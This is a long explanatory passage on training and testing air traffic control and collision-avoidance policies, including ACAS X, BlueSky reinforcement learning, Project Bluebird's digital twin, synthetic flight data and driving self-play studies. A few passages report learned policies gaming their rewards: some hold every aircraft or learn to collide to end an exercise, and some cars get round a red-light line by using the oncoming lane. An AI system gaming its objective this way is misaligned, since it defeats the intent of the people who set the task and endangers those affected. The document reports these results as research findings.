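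Other behaviour came straight from the assumptions. The policy never issued a first advisory in the last five seconds, because the modelled pilot always took five seconds to respond. A real pilot might respond faster, so a late advisory could still help. In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer warn that safety can suffer when pilots depart from a fixed response like this one, and replace it with a range of possible responses. ACAS X now uses a probability distribution for the pilot's response delay.

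Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos ran both systems through a million simulated head-on encounters:

| | Computed policy | TCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Near mid-air collisions | 3 | 169 |
| Encounters with an alert | 690,406 | 994,317 |
| Strengthened advisories | 92,946 | 40,470 |
| Reversed advisories | 9,569 | 197,315 |

The gap is impressive but overstates the computed policy's advantage, because the designers tested the policy on encounters from the same model they used to compute it. They also made the encounters unusually dangerous, with about 13% set to pass within 100 feet vertically if nobody acted. They present the test as a stress test, not an estimate of safety in real airspace.

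### Where the radar data came in

For a more realistic test, the designers needed encounters that resembled real ones. Encounter models, which engineers had already used to test TCAS, generate only the minute or so in which two aircraft come close. Simulating ordinary traffic would take too long, because at the real collision rate, even a billion simulated hours would contain only one or two collisions.

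To build an encounter model, engineers search recorded radar tracks for pairs of aircraft that came near each other and extract variables such as altitude, speed, turn rate and vertical speed. They then fit a joint probability distribution, which preserves the links between variables. Aircraft at high altitude tend to fly faster, for example, so a model that drew altitude and speed separately would produce combinations that never occur. Engineers can sample as many new encounters as they want from the distribution. A program simulates each one, including sensor errors, with and without the collision avoidance system and counts the near collisions.

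Earlier models of this kind used as few as 1,683 recorded encounters. The one that Lincoln Laboratory built for the US used 427,367, from 134 radar sites, according to Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008). Katz and colleagues describe the data as nine months of tracks covering much of the continental United States.

The team also replayed more than 100,000 real encounters in which TCAS had issued an alert. They tested particular procedures, such as approaches to parallel runways, and added pilot and controller errors. They also altered tracks from before TCAS existed to make them harder than anything in the data. *ACAS X*, a page from the Massachusetts computing centre MGHPCC, puts the total at billions of simulated flight hours.

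ACAS X also used records, but differently from the runway tool in the previous section. Its designers used radar data to learn how aircraft move when they come close, and could also use it to estimate numbers such as the size of random vertical accelerations. They did not use the data to teach the system which advisories to give, since those came from the costs and the calculation.

In the 2012 results, 4.8% of the near collisions that would occur with no system on board still occurred with ACAS X, compared with 9.0% with TCAS, a reduction of about 46%. ACAS X also issued 56% fewer advisories than TCAS when two aircraft were flying level and deliberately 500 feet apart. That situation accounted for about half of all TCAS advisories recorded in the US, so pilots would notice the reduction.

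On approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, however, ACAS X issued 2,783 more advisories than TCAS, an increase of over a third. Kochenderfer and colleagues trace this to the optimisation model, which did not include parallel approaches. The system therefore did not account for the likelihood that an aircraft converging with the neighbouring runway's traffic would soon straighten out. The cause could be found without working through thousands of rules, but the system had to be tested on traffic outside its model.

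Experts reviewed the simulation results for ACAS X and asked for changes, and the designers tuned the policy and ran it again, six times in all. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes this tuning as a search for advisories that were both safe and acceptable to pilots and controllers. Simulation made each round quick, although ACAS X still needed years of validation before it became an international standard.

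### When the table gets too big

The table works because a collision encounter is short and usually involves two aircraft. Adding a second intruder with its own altitude, vertical speed and time to closest approach would multiply the number of states by 21 × 21 × 41, to about 158 billion. ACAS X avoids this by looking up each intruder separately and choosing the action with the best worst-case result across all of them. This shortcut is reasonable in the last minute before a collision, when a second intruder is rare. But a controller manages a whole sector, with many aircraft, routes and agreed exit levels, and no table of this kind could cover it.

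Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, which estimates the value of states it has never visited from similar states it has visited. It also doesn't need the transition probabilities written out, because a simulator only has to produce one next state at a time and the system learns the averages through practice. Katz and colleagues caution that policies trained this way are often brittle and need careful tuning to be safe. *Optimizing Collision Avoidance in Dense Airspace using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Egorov and Kochenderfer, 2019) keeps an existing collision avoidance method and uses reinforcement learning only to compute corrections for crowded airspace.

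Many systems for keeping aircraft separated use two networks that are trained together. One chooses actions, and the other predicts the total reward that will follow. Training makes an action more likely in similar situations if it turns out better than predicted, and less likely if it turns out worse.

Researchers often train these systems in BlueSky, an open-source air traffic simulator from Delft University of Technology. Brittain and Wei were among the first to do so. Their system kept aircraft 3 miles apart on crossing routes, but it could only change their speed, and all the aircraft flew at the same altitude. Later systems added turns, but most still left out climbs and descents.

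### Making the traffic worse on purpose

Dangerous events are rare in realistic simulated traffic too, so most training steps teach the system little about avoiding them. *Analysis of the impact of traffic density on training of reinforcement learning* (Groot, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra, 2024), a study from Delft, tests adding more aircraft as a simple remedy.

The aircraft were small drones in BlueSky, flying in 16 layers, each 50 feet deep, over a disc 3 kilometres in radius. Drones in the same layer headed in roughly the same direction. About one in twenty had to move to another layer, and the learned policy controlled only those. The rest flew straight ahead and did not avoid other drones. A loss of separation meant coming within 50 metres of another drone in the same layer. The policy received its own drone's speed, heading and distance from the target layer, along with details of up to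 three nearby drones, and could change speed, heading and rate of climb or descent. Its reward at each step was −0.25 for each drone it was too close to, and zero otherwise.

The first experiment trained and tested the policy at the same density. The comparison was a geometric rule that makes the smallest change of velocity needed to avoid a conflict. The figures are losses of separation per 1,000 changes of layer:

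| Drones per square nautical mile | Geometric rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.6 | 5.0 |
| 50 | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| 100 | 7.7 | 6.4 |
| 150 | 12.3 | 12.0 |
| 200 | 18.2 | 20.4 |
| 300 | 35.0 | 24.5 |

The learned policy did almost twice as badly as the rule in light traffic but 30% better in the heaviest traffic. The trend was uneven, and the rule did better again at 200.

In the second experiment, Groot and colleagues trained policies at 25, 300 and 2,000 drones per square mile and tested each at densities from 25 to 300. The highest training density put about 16,500 drones over the disc. The policy trained at that density had fewer losses of separation than policies trained at the test density, at nearly every density tested. It also beat the geometric rule except in the lightest traffic, where the two were about equal.

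Having more losses of separation to learn from would explain part of this, but variety seems to matter too. The policies trained at 300 and 2,000 performed about equally up to a density of 150, above which the policy trained at 2,000 did better. Groot and colleagues attribute this to its greater practice with conflicts among several drones at once. That policy also learned to get into fewer conflicts in the first place, although the reward had no term for this.

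*Safety Enhancement for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Separation Assurance* (2021) supports half of this finding. A policy trained on aircraft arriving every 3 to 6 minutes did poorly when they arrived every 2.6 to 3 minutes. In one airspace, it scored 18.8 in this denser traffic, compared with 28.0 in traffic lighter than it had trained on.

But more traffic does not always help. *Integrated Conflict Management for UAM with Strategic Demand Capacity Balancing* (2023), a study of air taxis and similar aircraft, found that overcrowded training could produce useless policies. Some put every aircraft into a holding pattern to avoid conflicts. Others could learn to collide, because a collision ended the exercise and prevented further penalties. The study therefore limited the traffic before training began. Training took 150,000 exercises and about four hours on two graphics cards.

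The Delft policy may have avoided this problem because it controlled so few of the drones. It couldn't stop the traffic, and a drone that waited between layers still had others flying toward it. If so, the result would be harder to repeat in a sector where one system controls every aircraft. The result is also least convincing in light traffic, where the geometric rule did just as well and the learned policy's losses of separation became more severe. Controlled airspace for airliners is much emptier than airspace full of drones, so the result is better evidence for practising difficult conflicts than for training at any particular traffic density.

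### Opaque policies and constant corrections

*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* raises three objections to reinforcement learning for this work: the learned policies are opaque, they tend to make constant small corrections, and researchers often simplify the training environment to get them to learn at all.

ACAS X is also opaque, since nobody can tell what it will do by reading millions of costs. Its designers therefore fix most of the variables and plot the best action for the remaining two. This is how they noticed the delay at equal altitudes. The method is practical with five variables but much harder with a network whose input covers a whole sector.

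In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025) trained a network to steer one aircraft around a circular no-fly zone, then measured how strongly its estimated reward responded to small changes in each input. The zone's coordinates mattered most when the aircraft was near the zone, and the distance to the destination mattered most when it was near the destination. However, the zone was always in the middle of the map. Because its coordinates never changed during training, the network's response to a change in them is weak evidence of how it steers.

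The objection is to learned policies, not to simulation. The same paper proposes an alternative, Agent Mallard, which chooses from a list of strategies based on expert advice and tests every plan in a simulator before issuing an instruction. The tests include slow pilots and a 15-minute loss of radio contact.

The second objection is easier to test. A learned policy can adjust an aircraft's heading every few seconds, but a controller has to speak each instruction over a shared radio channel and a pilot has to carry it out. Online action-stacking addresses this problem in two stages.

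During training, the policy can turn an aircraft 10 degrees left or right or do nothing, which gives five possible actions with two aircraft. Each instruction sets a damping penalty to 1 point, and the penalty then shrinks by 0.1 per step until it reaches zero after ten steps, or one minute. A new instruction resets it to 1. Before weighting, the penalties for seven turns spaced a minute apart would total 7 × 5.5 = 38.5 points, while those for seven turns on consecutive steps would total 11.5, so the policy learns to wait and then give its instructions in a burst.

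The second stage happens when the trained policy runs. The program holds the aircraft's position fixed and queries the policy for an action. If the action is "turn right 10 degrees", the program updates the assigned heading and queries the policy again. It stops when the policy returns no action or switches to the other aircraft, then adds up the turns. Seven 10-degree right turns become one instruction to turn right 70 degrees, which is what a controller would say.

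The researchers first tested this on guiding two aircraft along their routes for half an hour, without having to keep them apart. Over 100 exercises, a policy with no damping averaged 113 instructions. Damping cut this to 14.5, and stacking halved it to 7.2. A policy that could choose any turn up to 90 degrees, with 37 possible actions, averaged 6.3, not a significant difference.

Keeping the aircraft apart was harder. The stacked policy had one loss of separation in 100 exercises, and the 37-action policy had nine after the same amount of training. This supports the argument for keeping the choices simple during training. But the stacked policy now gave an average of 81 instructions per exercise, or one every 22 seconds for just two aircraft. That is about 40 per aircraft, and the researchers' target in training was fewer than 30. So action-stacking resolves the objection for navigation,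 but only partly for separation, the task that matters more. One loss of separation in 100 easy exercises would also be far too many in service.

### Simplified training environments

The third objection also applies to these experiments. Both aircraft in the separation test were Boeing 757s at 30,000 feet in an invented sector, and the policy could only turn them. The researchers trained climbs and descents separately, with one aircraft and nothing to avoid.

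They did make the safety reward more realistic than usual. Many earlier systems lost points only when aircraft actually came too close. A controller has to do better than that and leave aircraft on paths that would stay safe even if the radio failed. The reward in this study therefore depends on the current distance d between the aircraft and on the closest distance m that they are predicted to reach without further instructions. When d is below 150 miles, it is

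(d/150 − 1) × exp(−(m/5)²).

The crossing pair starts about 59 miles apart and is on course to pass 2.1 miles apart. The reward at the first step is therefore −0.51, more than five minutes before their closest approach. It would be only −0.01 if they were going to pass 10 miles apart. This reward favors acting early, while a penalty applied only after a loss of separation would let a policy delay its turn until the last moment.

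Other simplifications are harder to remove by changing the reward. The Delft drones that stayed in their layers never reacted to other traffic, and in the first ACAS X model every pilot took exactly five seconds to respond. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer could replace that pilot with one whose response time varied more, but even a developer who trains entirely in simulation needs records of how real pilots behave to choose realistic delays.

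## The case for building simulators from records and training on both

Besides pilots' response times, developers can take other data from records, such as how fast aircraft climb, how far off wind forecasts are, and where traffic enters a sector. On this view, developers can use both records and simulation. They can use the records to make the simulator realistic, then run it to see what would happen after instructions that no controller gave.

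Engineers can stop there, as the designers of ACAS X did, or they can also use records to guide the policy while it trains in simulation. Air traffic researchers have worked mostly on the simulator. Driving researchers have done more to guide the policy with records, and have compared imitation, simulation and a mixture of the two on the same tests.

### How the Bluebird twin works

A digital twin is a simulator that engineers build from the data of one real system and keep updated to match it. Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, built one of the London Area Control Centre. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) describes the project's core goal as providing a place to train and test AI agents for air traffic control.

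The twin starts from records of more than 20 million flights since 2016. Radar gives each aircraft's position, altitude, heading and speed about every six seconds. NATS's control system adds the flight plans, the controllers' instructions and the sectors that were open. Routes and sector boundaries change, so the twin uses the airspace map in force on the day of each flight. A live feed supplies current traffic.

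The centre combines its 32 basic sectors to balance workload, so between 5 and 15 are usually active. The user chooses one or more sectors to simulate, and the twin replays the recorded traffic everywhere else. Aircraft therefore approach the chosen sectors along the paths they flew, at the original times and levels. When control of an aircraft passes to one of those sectors, the twin stops replaying the aircraft's record and starts calculating its movement. The aircraft then responds to the policy's instructions and stays simulated until it leaves the airspace.

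This gives the policy a realistic mix of traffic without requiring a model of the whole network. But replayed aircraft can't react. If the policy sends an aircraft into the next sector at an unexpected level, the recorded traffic there will still fly as it did on the day it was recorded. Users can limit the problem by simulating the neighbouring sectors too, or by having people control them. The twin also retains the agreements between sectors about where and at what level to hand aircraft over, and measures how well the policy complies with them.

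The policy can give most of the instructions that London controllers commonly use. It can send an aircraft direct to a waypoint, turn it, change its speed, or tell it to be level by a certain point. These options are much broader than the 10-degree turns in the action-stacking experiments. A simple simulated pilot carries out each instruction after a delay, and users can set the pilot to misunderstand instructions.

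### Aircraft that differ from one another

To move the aircraft, the twin starts from BADA, EUROCONTROL's standard model of aircraft performance. BADA rests on an energy balance:

(T − D) × V = m × g × (rate of climb) + m × V × (rate of change of speed).

T is thrust, D is drag, V is airspeed, m is mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Any engine power left after overcoming drag goes into climbing or speeding up, so small differences in thrust can have a large effect. If drag is half of thrust and the speed is steady, an aircraft with 10% less thrust climbs 20% more slowly.

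On its own, BADA gives every aircraft of one type the same thrust, drag and speed at a given altitude. Pepper and colleagues replace these fixed values with curves drawn at random from distributions fitted to past flights. They describe each recorded curve, such as speed against altitude, as an average plus a few typical deviations, which reduces a flight to a handful of numbers. They then fit a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to those numbers. To create a new aircraft, the twin draws a set of numbers, rebuilds the curves and solves the energy equations. Climb rates therefore vary from one Boeing 737 to another, but only within the limit set by the energy balance. Because the flights were over London, the curves also reflect local procedures and the habits of the airlines that fly there.

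The twin treats wind similarly, giving the policy a forecast while a different, hidden "true" wind moves the aircraft. For past traffic, the forecast is the one the UK Met Office issued, and the true wind comes from a later reconstruction of the weather that combines observations with a numerical model. So the policy has to cope with the kind of forecast error controllers face.

Pepper and colleagues give two reasons for this randomness. Many learning methods will memorise the noise-free paths of a deterministic simulator and then do badly with real traffic. A safety test also has to include improbable but plausible climb rates, speeds and delays, which a deterministic simulator never produces.

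Suppose a policy has to get an aircraft 5,000 feet higher before it crosses another aircraft's path in four minutes. If every aircraft of that type climbs at 1,500 feet per minute in the simulator, the climb takes three minutes and 20 seconds, and the policy will learn that an instruction to climb always works in this situation. A heavily loaded aircraft that manages only 1,100 feet per minute would need more than four and a half minutes, so it would still be climbing when the paths crossed. If the simulator had varied the climb rates, the policy would sometimes have failed during training and learned to give the instruction earlier or turn the aircraft instead.

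A driving study offers some direct evidence for the first reason. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies in one simulator and tested them in another, CARLA, where cars respond differently to the controls. During training, they multiplied every steering and acceleration command by a hidden factor between 0.9 and 1.1. Policies trained without this variation steered too much or too little in CARLA and made no meaningful progress. Even this crude variation, whose range didn't come from records of real cars, was enough to stop the policy from relying on one exact response to the controls.

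The twin's variation is better grounded, but it also has limits. The model draws its curves for an aircraft type and doesn't yet adjust them to the individual aircraft on the radar. The twin covers en route airspace in detail but has only a simplified version of the busier, lower airspace around London's airports. Users also have to set up emergencies such as radio failures and cabin decompressions by hand, so their realism depends on whoever writes the scenario.

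Adding detail to a simulation also slows practice. The speed of 200 times real time applies only to the simplest scenarios. A simulation of a single sector runs at about 50 times real time, and one of the whole London area at about 10. Without several copies running in parallel, 10,000 hours of traffic would take just over eight days to simulate for one sector and about six weeks for the whole area. The action-stacking experiments ran much faster, but they simulated only two aircraft in an invented sector.

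Other researchers can now try a version of the twin through *BluebirdATC*, Project Bluebird's open-source release, which includes environments for reinforcement learning. Pepper and colleagues had planned to leave proprietary and licensed components out of the public version, so it probably doesn't include NATS's full records.

### Generating the records themselves

Synthetic data is another way to address the shortage of records. A generative model learns the statistical patterns in real records and produces similar new records. The SynthAIr project, which ran from 2023 to 2026 under SESAR, the European air traffic research programme, tried this for flight schedules, delays and landing paths.

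*How we trained aviation AI on data that never existed* (Ruocco, Ragosta and Spitieris, 2026) opens with the claim that models trained on generated data outperform models trained on real data in some cases. The article later shows that this claim rests on a single experiment in predicting departure delays on US domestic flights. Ruocco and colleagues call it one result and not a general conclusion.

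The likely source is Aly and Sharpanskykh's *Synthetic Flight Data Generation Using Generative Models* (2026), which used public data on US domestic flights. Its abstract makes the weaker claim that delay predictions from synthetic data were about as accurate as those from real data. A generated dataset could conceivably do better by smoothing noise or filling gaps between sparse records. But the generator learned from the same records, so any further information must come from its built-in assumptions.

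The project's larger test, on European flights, found no such advantage. Murad and Ruocco (2025), in *Pre-Tactical Flight-Delay and Turnaround Forecasting with Synthetic Aviation Data*, took 1.74 million flights from four months of 2019 and set aside a fifth for testing. They trained four generators on the rest, then trained five standard prediction methods on the real data and again on each generated dataset. They tested all of them on the real flights they had set aside. The methods predicted departure delay, arrival delay and turnaround time (the time an aircraft spends on the ground between flights) from the published schedule alone.

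The best generator, REaLTabFormer, treats a flight record much as a language model treats a sentence. It produces one item at a time, each depending on those before it, so the airline affects the choice of aircraft type and both affect the delay. Murad and Ruocco scored each generator by how much predictive performance survived the switch from real to generated data:

| Task | Score with REaLTabFormer's data | Best R² with real data |
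|---|---|---|
| Departure delay | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| Arrival delay | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| Turnaround time | 0.97 | 0.44 |

R² is the share of the variation that a prediction explains. Models trained on the generated data predicted nearly as well as those trained on real data, but even the models trained on real data explained less than half of the variation. The choice of generator also mattered a great deal. The simplest one, a statistical method called a Gaussian copula, scored between 0.42 and 0.56.

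The score averages two ratios of synthetic to real performance, each capped at 1, so it could not have shown generated data outperforming real data overall. But Murad and Ruocco also report the underlying errors, which for turnaround and departure delay were 3% to 4% higher with REaLTabFormer's data than with real data.

SynthAIr's work on landing paths may be more useful to an airport with few records. The researchers trained a model on landings at Zurich and then adjusted it with 5% of the Dublin data, or about a week of landings. The adjusted model produced better Dublin paths than a model trained from scratch on all the Dublin data. The method worked reliably with one family of generators and less well with another, and the researchers tried only one pair of airports. Because the training data from both airports was real, the result is evidence that records from one place can help in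 another, but it provides little evidence about whether generated data can replace real data.

A policy cannot practise on synthetic records because, like real ones, they don't respond to its actions. The landing-path models learn statistics but not the limits on what an aircraft can do, which the Bluebird twin gets from its energy equations. Synthetic data therefore suits forecasting and flow management better than separation. It can also help developers whose access to real data is restricted, if someone with access trains the generator.

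The obvious reason to train on simulated data as well as records is to cover rare events. *Generative Augmentation of Imbalanced Flight Records for Flight Diversion Prediction* (2026) does this for diversions, which are scarce in flight records. Ruocco and colleagues still list the systematic modelling of rare events as an open problem, and rate all of the project's results at the lowest technology readiness level.

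### Copying drivers while penalising crashes

In driving, researchers have tested training the policy itself on both records and simulation. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) describes an early large experiment from Waymo, the self-driving car company. The experiment used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. In the simulator, the policy drove one car, and every other vehicle and pedestrian repeated its recorded movements.

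Their method maximises the sum of two terms:

expected total reward + λ × average log π(a | s) over the recorded situations.

The second term, weighted by λ, is the objective used in plain imitation learning. The reward covers only safety. It is zero while the car stays at least a metre from other vehicles and falls by one point for each metre closer, with a similar penalty near the edge of the road. The policy learns from both terms in familiar situations, but only the reward can guide it in situations that the human drivers never met. Lu and colleagues can keep the reward this simple because the policy learns ordinary driving behaviour from the recordings.

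They compared the mixture with three alternatives. One was plain copying. Another was closed-loop imitation, in which the policy practises in the simulator and training rewards it for driving that looks human. The last was reinforcement learning with the same safety reward and no imitation. A separate model rated how likely each segment was to end in a collision or near miss, and all four methods did best overall when they trained on the hardest tenth. The table shows the share of test segments in which the car hit something or left the road, and how far it travelled compared with the human driver:

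| Method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all segments | Distance covered, all segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain copying | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Mixture | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

On the hardest segments, the mixture failed 38% less often than the best imitation-only method. On the full test set, closed-loop imitation failed slightly less often than the mixture and covered more distance. These results fit the argument for combining imitation with a reward, which should help most where human examples are scarce. But because the mixture drove less far, some of its safety may have come from going slowly. Lu and colleagues found that a small extra reward for progress recovered much of the distance with little loss of safety.

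Replayed traffic also distorted the results. Of 40 failures examined for the mixture, 15 were collisions in which a recorded vehicle drove into the car because the car was no longer where the human driver had been. A real driver would often have braked. For closed-loop imitation, 6 of 40 failures were collisions of this kind. The Bluebird twin has the same problem at the edges of its simulated sectors.

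### Practising against copies of itself

In self-play, one policy drives every vehicle, so the simulator doesn't need replayed traffic. The surrounding traffic improves as the policy does. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a policy this way at Apple, using a simulator called Gigaflow and no recordings of human driving. Training covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics chips.

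Copies of one policy could easily become too predictable to each other, so the researchers varied them. Each simulated driver received its own random weights for the parts of the reward, which made some cautious and others willing to run red lights. No driver could observe another's weights or destination. Up to 5% of drivers sometimes failed to see other vehicles, and up to 10% braked hard for no reason. The researchers also discarded about 80% of the training experience, keeping the moments when an action turned out clearly better or worse than expected. In a smaller trial without this filter, the policy performed worse.

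Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the finished policy on three driving benchmarks without further training. On nuPlan, which starts from recorded scenes in four cities, it scored 93.8 out of 100, compared with 92.2 for the best earlier system. On scenes from Waymo's recordings, it collided in 0.43% of cases, while a policy trained to copy human drivers collided in 4.6%. The researchers examined all 187 of its collisions and judged only five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. Most of the others happened because simulated traffic swerved into the car or vehicles were already overlapping when the scene began.

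The reported average of 17.5 years of driving between incidents is much less informative, because all the other drivers were copies of the same policy with cautious settings. The whole study took place in simulation, and the policy received the positions of nearby vehicles directly instead of detecting them in camera images.

The policy also learned from people's ideas of good driving, but through its reward instead of through recordings. The reward has nine parts, covering things like staying in lane, stopping at red lights, driving smoothly and not reversing. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call it minimalistic, but later researchers complain of the work needed to tune it.

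Sisask and colleagues followed Gigaflow's training method on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use the result in a real car, and found that much depends on those details. On three sets of CARLA routes, their policies scored between 17 and 30 out of 100, compared with 92 to 99 for Gigaflow. Their networks were about a tenth of the size and had much less training, so scale may explain part of the gap, but some of the failures had more specific causes.

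The training simulator penalised a car for crossing a line across its own lane while the light was red. Some cars learned to go round the line by using the oncoming lane, which accounted for about 16% of the red-light violations the researchers examined. In most of the other violations, the car had crossed the line before the light turned red. Training allowed this, but CARLA counts it as a violation unless the car is fully inside the junction by then.

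The policies also developed their own rules about who goes first. In 63 tests, one car approached a junction on the main road while another approached on a side road with a give-way line. The cars never collided, but the one on the main road gave way in 59% of the tests. Hiding the line from the policy changed the outcome only once. The convention worked well among copies of the policy, but a human driver on the side road would expect main-road traffic to keep going.

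### Thirty minutes of human driving

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, tried to fix such conventions with a small number of recordings. They first trained a policy to copy human drivers and then froze it. This policy, which they call the anchor, is not especially good. They next trained a new policy by self-play, with 1 point for reaching its destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. During this practice they added a penalty for differing from the anchor:

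λ × Σ τ(a | s) × log [τ(a | s) / π(a | s)].

Here τ is the anchor's probability for an action, π is the new policy's, and the sum covers all actions. In the crossing-pair example, an anchor that copies controllers would give a turn a probability of 0.7 and a level change 0.3. If the new policy gives them 0.35 and 0.15, and gives doing nothing the remaining 0.5, the sum is log 2, or about 0.69. If the new policy matches the anchor, the sum is zero. Training can still move the policy away from the anchor where doing so earns enough extra reward.

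Lu and colleagues applied their imitation term in recorded situations, whereas this penalty applies in situations the policy reaches on its own, where an imitating policy starts to drift. The anchor's guidance may be poor there, and the researchers say they don't fully understand how practice corrects it. Still, the finished policies performed much better than their anchors.

The main test used 10,000 unseen scenes of about nine seconds each, in which every other road user repeated its recorded movements. The comparison was SMART, a leading imitation method with some additional training in simulation. A further test put copies of each policy in control of all the traffic:

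| Training | Human driving data | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Collisions among copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation (SMART) | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 16.8% | 9.5% |
| Imitation (SMART) | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% | 6.1% |
| Self-play only | None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Self-play with anchor | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Self-play with anchor | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
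| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 0.0% |

Self-play with half an hour of recordings caused a third as many collisions as self-play alone, and fewer than half as many as imitation with 52 days of recordings. The remaining collisions were also less severe. With three hours of recordings, 2% of collisions involved a change of speed above 15 miles per hour, compared with 23% for self-play alone. The anchored policies kept a greater distance and took longer to reach their destinations, as people do.

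Policies trained with the anchor left the road about twice as often as those trained without it, and the headline figures don't include these failures. If the two kinds of failure never overlap, the total falls only from 2.7% to 2.1% with 30 minutes of data, and to 1.8% with three hours. The combination still has the lowest total in the table, but by a smaller margin. In the 200 most difficult scenes, its at-fault collision rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%.

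Researchers have not settled how much human data self-play needs, if any. *SPACeR* (2025) also guides self-play with a model of human driving, but that model is large and, according to Cornelisse and colleagues, was trained on the full Waymo dataset. *SHRED* (2026) uses no human trajectories, and gives cars, cyclists and pedestrians their own rewards and ways of moving. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) also uses no human trajectories, and it handles camera images, which Gigaflow left out. It reports the best results so far on one closed-loop driving benchmark.

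### From roads to airspace

The driving experiments are good evidence that practice and human examples correct different faults. Practice teaches a policy to recover from situations that people rarely get into, and examples stop it from developing habits that people don't expect. Both faults could occur in air traffic, but air traffic differs from the experiments in several ways.

Each car on a road makes its own decisions, so it makes sense for copies of one policy to drive them all. In controlled airspace, one controller instructs every aircraft in a sector, and the pilots mostly comply, so copies of a policy would interact at the boundaries between sectors. They might develop conventions there that only work between copies, such as handing aircraft over at an unusual level, much as the Tartu cars gave way on the main road. These conventions would matter as soon as a human controller took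 over the next sector.

A policy trained against replayed traffic may do worse when other traffic responds to it. Cornelisse and colleagues also trained policies with recorded traffic instead of self-play. These had the lowest at-fault collision rate of all when they drove among recordings, at 0.2% to 0.3%, but the rate was 0.8% to 1.2% when copies of the policy drove every car. They had become good at dealing with traffic that never responds. A policy trained in one sector of the Bluebird twin, surrounded by recorded traffic, could do well for the same reason. The driving tests also lasted only around ten seconds, which left little time for the replay to become unrealistic, whereas a controller's instruction can affect traffic for many minutes.

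The 30-minute figure does not carry over directly to air traffic, either. At ten decisions a second, half an hour of driving provides 18,000 examples. Henderson and colleagues used records from the London Middle Sector that average about 54 instructions an hour. At that rate, half an hour would provide fewer than 30, and collecting 18,000 would take about two weeks. Moments when the controller chose to say nothing also count as examples, but a model would learn very little from most of them. An anchor for air traffic would probably need weeks of records from a sector, which is still a small part of what NATS holds.

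The main safety rule in air traffic, keeping aircraft separated, is easy to write down, and a program can check it at every step. This is an advantage over driving, where Sisask and colleagues could not find a general way to calculate whether a car had given way properly and so suggest learning this from human data. In air traffic, controllers' examples may therefore be less important for teaching a policy what is safe than for teaching it when to act, how many instructions to give and what controllers in the next sector will expect.

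The driving results also fall far short of the reliability that separation requires. An at-fault collision rate of 0.6% in nine-second scenes is about one collision every 25 minutes. A method that cuts such a rate by two-thirds may not do the same for failures that are thousands of times rarer. No published experiment seems to compare imitation, simulation and a mixture of the two in the same real sector. Project Bluebird is well placed to run one because it has both the controllers' instructions and a simulator of the airspace where they gave them.

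## Do the records hold enough critical events?

Project Bluebird's 20 million flights can be ample for training a system but far too few to show that it is safe. The system needs examples of a critical event to learn how to respond to it, while its developers need a long period of operation in which the event doesn't happen to show that the system is safe.

### Two events in 20 million flights

Suppose an emergency occurs on one flight in 10 million. In 20 million flights, it should occur twice on average, but the actual number depends on luck. When each flight has a tiny, independent chance of the event, the probability of seeing exactly k events is close to

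e^(−m) × m^k / k!,

where m is the expected number. With m = 2, the chance of seeing none is e^(−2), or about 14%, and the chance of seeing exactly one is about 27%. A developer with all of those records would therefore have roughly a two-in-five chance of finding one example or none.

The examples also need to cover different conditions. A response that suits two jets crossing in clear air may be wrong for a turboprop climbing past a thunderstorm. If the developer distinguishes six crossing geometries, four kinds of weather and five pairings of aircraft types, there are 120 combinations, and two events leave at least 118 without an example. An average of ten examples per combination would take 1,200 events, or 12 billion flights. Europe would need more than a thousand years to reach that many flights at its 2025 level of traffic.

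An event a hundred times as common would occur about 200 times in the same records. Even if each occurrence were equally likely to fall in any of the 120 combinations, about 23 combinations would still be empty. Real events cluster in the busiest conditions, so more combinations than that would be empty.

Empty combinations matter less when the right response changes gradually from one to the next, because a network can fill the gaps from similar cases. But sometimes the right response changes abruptly. In the last seconds before a collision, a small difference in height can decide whether an aircraft should climb or descend, and an average of the two would be useless.

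### The curse of rarity

Collecting more records adds critical events, but ordinary traffic grows in proportion, so critical events remain a small share of the data. Liu and Feng (2022) argue in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* that this imbalance makes learning difficult even when the total number of critical events is large.

Training changes each of a network's parameters according to the average push it gets from the examples, called the gradient. Suppose one example in a million is critical and pushes a parameter up by 1, which would improve safety, while every other example pushes it up or down by 1 at random. The average push is then one-millionth, but the random pushes leave an error of about 1/√n in an average over n examples. That error shrinks to one-millionth only when n reaches a trillion. If training ignored the ordinary examples, a million records would be enough,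 since they would include about one critical event.

The two numbers differ by a factor of a million, which is 1 divided by the share of critical examples. Liu and Feng prove that including ordinary examples multiplies the variance by at least this factor if those examples change the network's parameters as much, on average, as critical ones do. They expect this condition to come closest to holding early in training, when the parameters are still close to random. The increase in variance should be smaller once the network handles ordinary traffic well, because ordinary examples then change the parameters less.

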